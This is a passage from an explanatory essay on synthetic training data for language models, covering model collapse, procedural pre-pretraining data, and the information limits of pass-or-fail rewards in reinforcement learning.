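After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case but 1.55 times in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times. The generated samples don't improve on the estimate from real samples in either case, because they contain no new information.

The distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues showed the same pattern over one generation of language models. The student reached a lower loss than its equally large teacher when it trained on both real and generated text, but a higher loss when it trained on generated text alone. So unlike in the calculation, adding generated text to real text can improve a language model, because an ordinary training run doesn't extract everything the real text contains.

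Some researchers expect even small amounts of synthetic text to harm a model. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which it harmed a model with 124 million parameters when it made up 1 percent of a training set of simple stories. In their own experiments, which are better evidence about pretraining, they found no such harm from mixtures that included rewritten documents. The results for generated textbooks were closer to what model collapse predicts, with higher losses on many kinds of text, especially in short training runs. A model writing a textbook from keywords depends on its own knowledge and patterns because it has no real document to follow, as it would when rewriting.

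Kang and colleagues tested only one generation. Over several generations, developers may find it hard to keep real text separate, because the web now contains a lot of machine-written text. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues left every page collected in 2023 or later out of their natural text.

### Procedural data

A short program can produce an unlimited amount of structured data without a language model. In *pre-pretraining*, a model trains on such data before it starts on natural text. Researchers hope it will learn general skills, such as keeping track of nested structure, that carry over to language.

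*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of synthetic data. The first consists of sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. The second shows grids of cells that change over time according to a rule, with a new random rule for every sequence. The third requires the model to look up the value of a name declared earlier. The grids are the closest match to the task-diversity experiments, because the model can't store the rules in advance and has to infer each one from the sequence.

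With 100 million natural tokens and a total budget of 10^18 operations, spending any tested share of the budget on procedural data instead of further passes over the natural tokens raised the loss on natural text. But the best models had about 560 to 710 million parameters, so the budget allowed only about three passes, and text repeated so few times is still almost as good as fresh text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether procedural data or more repetition would be better for a developer who had already trained for 20 passes.

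The bracket sequences and grids did help a 336-million-parameter model trained on 50 or 100 million natural tokens when this procedural data was added to the full natural-language training instead of replacing part of it. With 1 billion natural tokens, the benefit disappeared in the best training setup. Procedural data also did not improve an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

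Stern and colleagues traced some earlier reports of larger benefits to the random starting values of the parameters. They reproduced one such result, in which a model trained first on grids had 5.4 percent better perplexity than a model trained without them. Changing the starting values improved the model without grids by 9 percent, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

Models also lost their skill at the procedural tasks soon after switching to natural text. Mixing the procedural data evenly throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve predictions of natural text. The evidence so far suggests that procedural data can reward general methods for its own tasks without making a model use more general methods for language.

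### Generated problems and reinforcement learning

Problems with checkable answers are more promising, because they are closer to what developers want models to do. In the earlier example, a table of answers is longer than a million-bit procedure once it covers more than 50,000 distinct cases. A program that generates arithmetic, coding or planning problems can easily produce more cases than that, and a model can't have stored the answer to a problem it has never seen.

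More problems don't help indefinitely, though. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studies mathematics data generated from web documents. According to Roberts and colleagues, the gains from this data leveled off at about 300 billion tokens, and larger models reached that point with fewer tokens. New examples can also be too varied for a model to learn from in a limited training run. Charton and Kempe's models, for instance, learned modular multiplication only when examples were repeated.

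In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a checker often gives only a pass or a fail. Such a result carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reward those that did better than the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The last column below gives the chance that a group of eight attempts has either result.

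| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Chance that all eight results are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |

A generator therefore has to produce problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. Even then, the model would need at least a million attempts to learn a million-bit procedure from pass-or-fail results. By the earlier estimates, about 350,000 tokens of natural text contain that much unpredictable information, although most of it isn't useful for solving problems.

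The same limit applies to stored answers. Conveying 20-bit answers to 100,000 problems would take at least 2 million attempts, so reinforcement learning is a slow way to store them. Ten million attempts carry at most 10 million bits, a negligible fraction of the 3.6 trillion bits that a trillion-parameter model could store. Reinforcement learning therefore can't fill the spare capacity of a large model. It can change which of its existing methods the model uses to produce answers, which may take only a few bits.

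Developers can then pass on the results to another model with a much richer signal. Motif Technologies used reinforcement learning to train six specialist versions of Motif 3 across 13 domains with automatic checkers. It trained a seventh specialist on worked examples of software engineering. It then combined all seven by training a single model on its own attempts, with the specialists as teachers. In this method, the teachers typically give feedback on every token instead of one result per attempt.

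Search may have its best chance of beating stored answers in reinforcement learning on new problems, where the model can try options and backtrack over a long chain of reasoning. But a pass-or-fail reward reinforces any method that gets the right answer. If the generator only puts new numbers into a fixed set of templates, the model can succeed with one narrow rule per template. The task-diversity experiments suggest that more problems from the same templates wouldn't lead it to a more general method.
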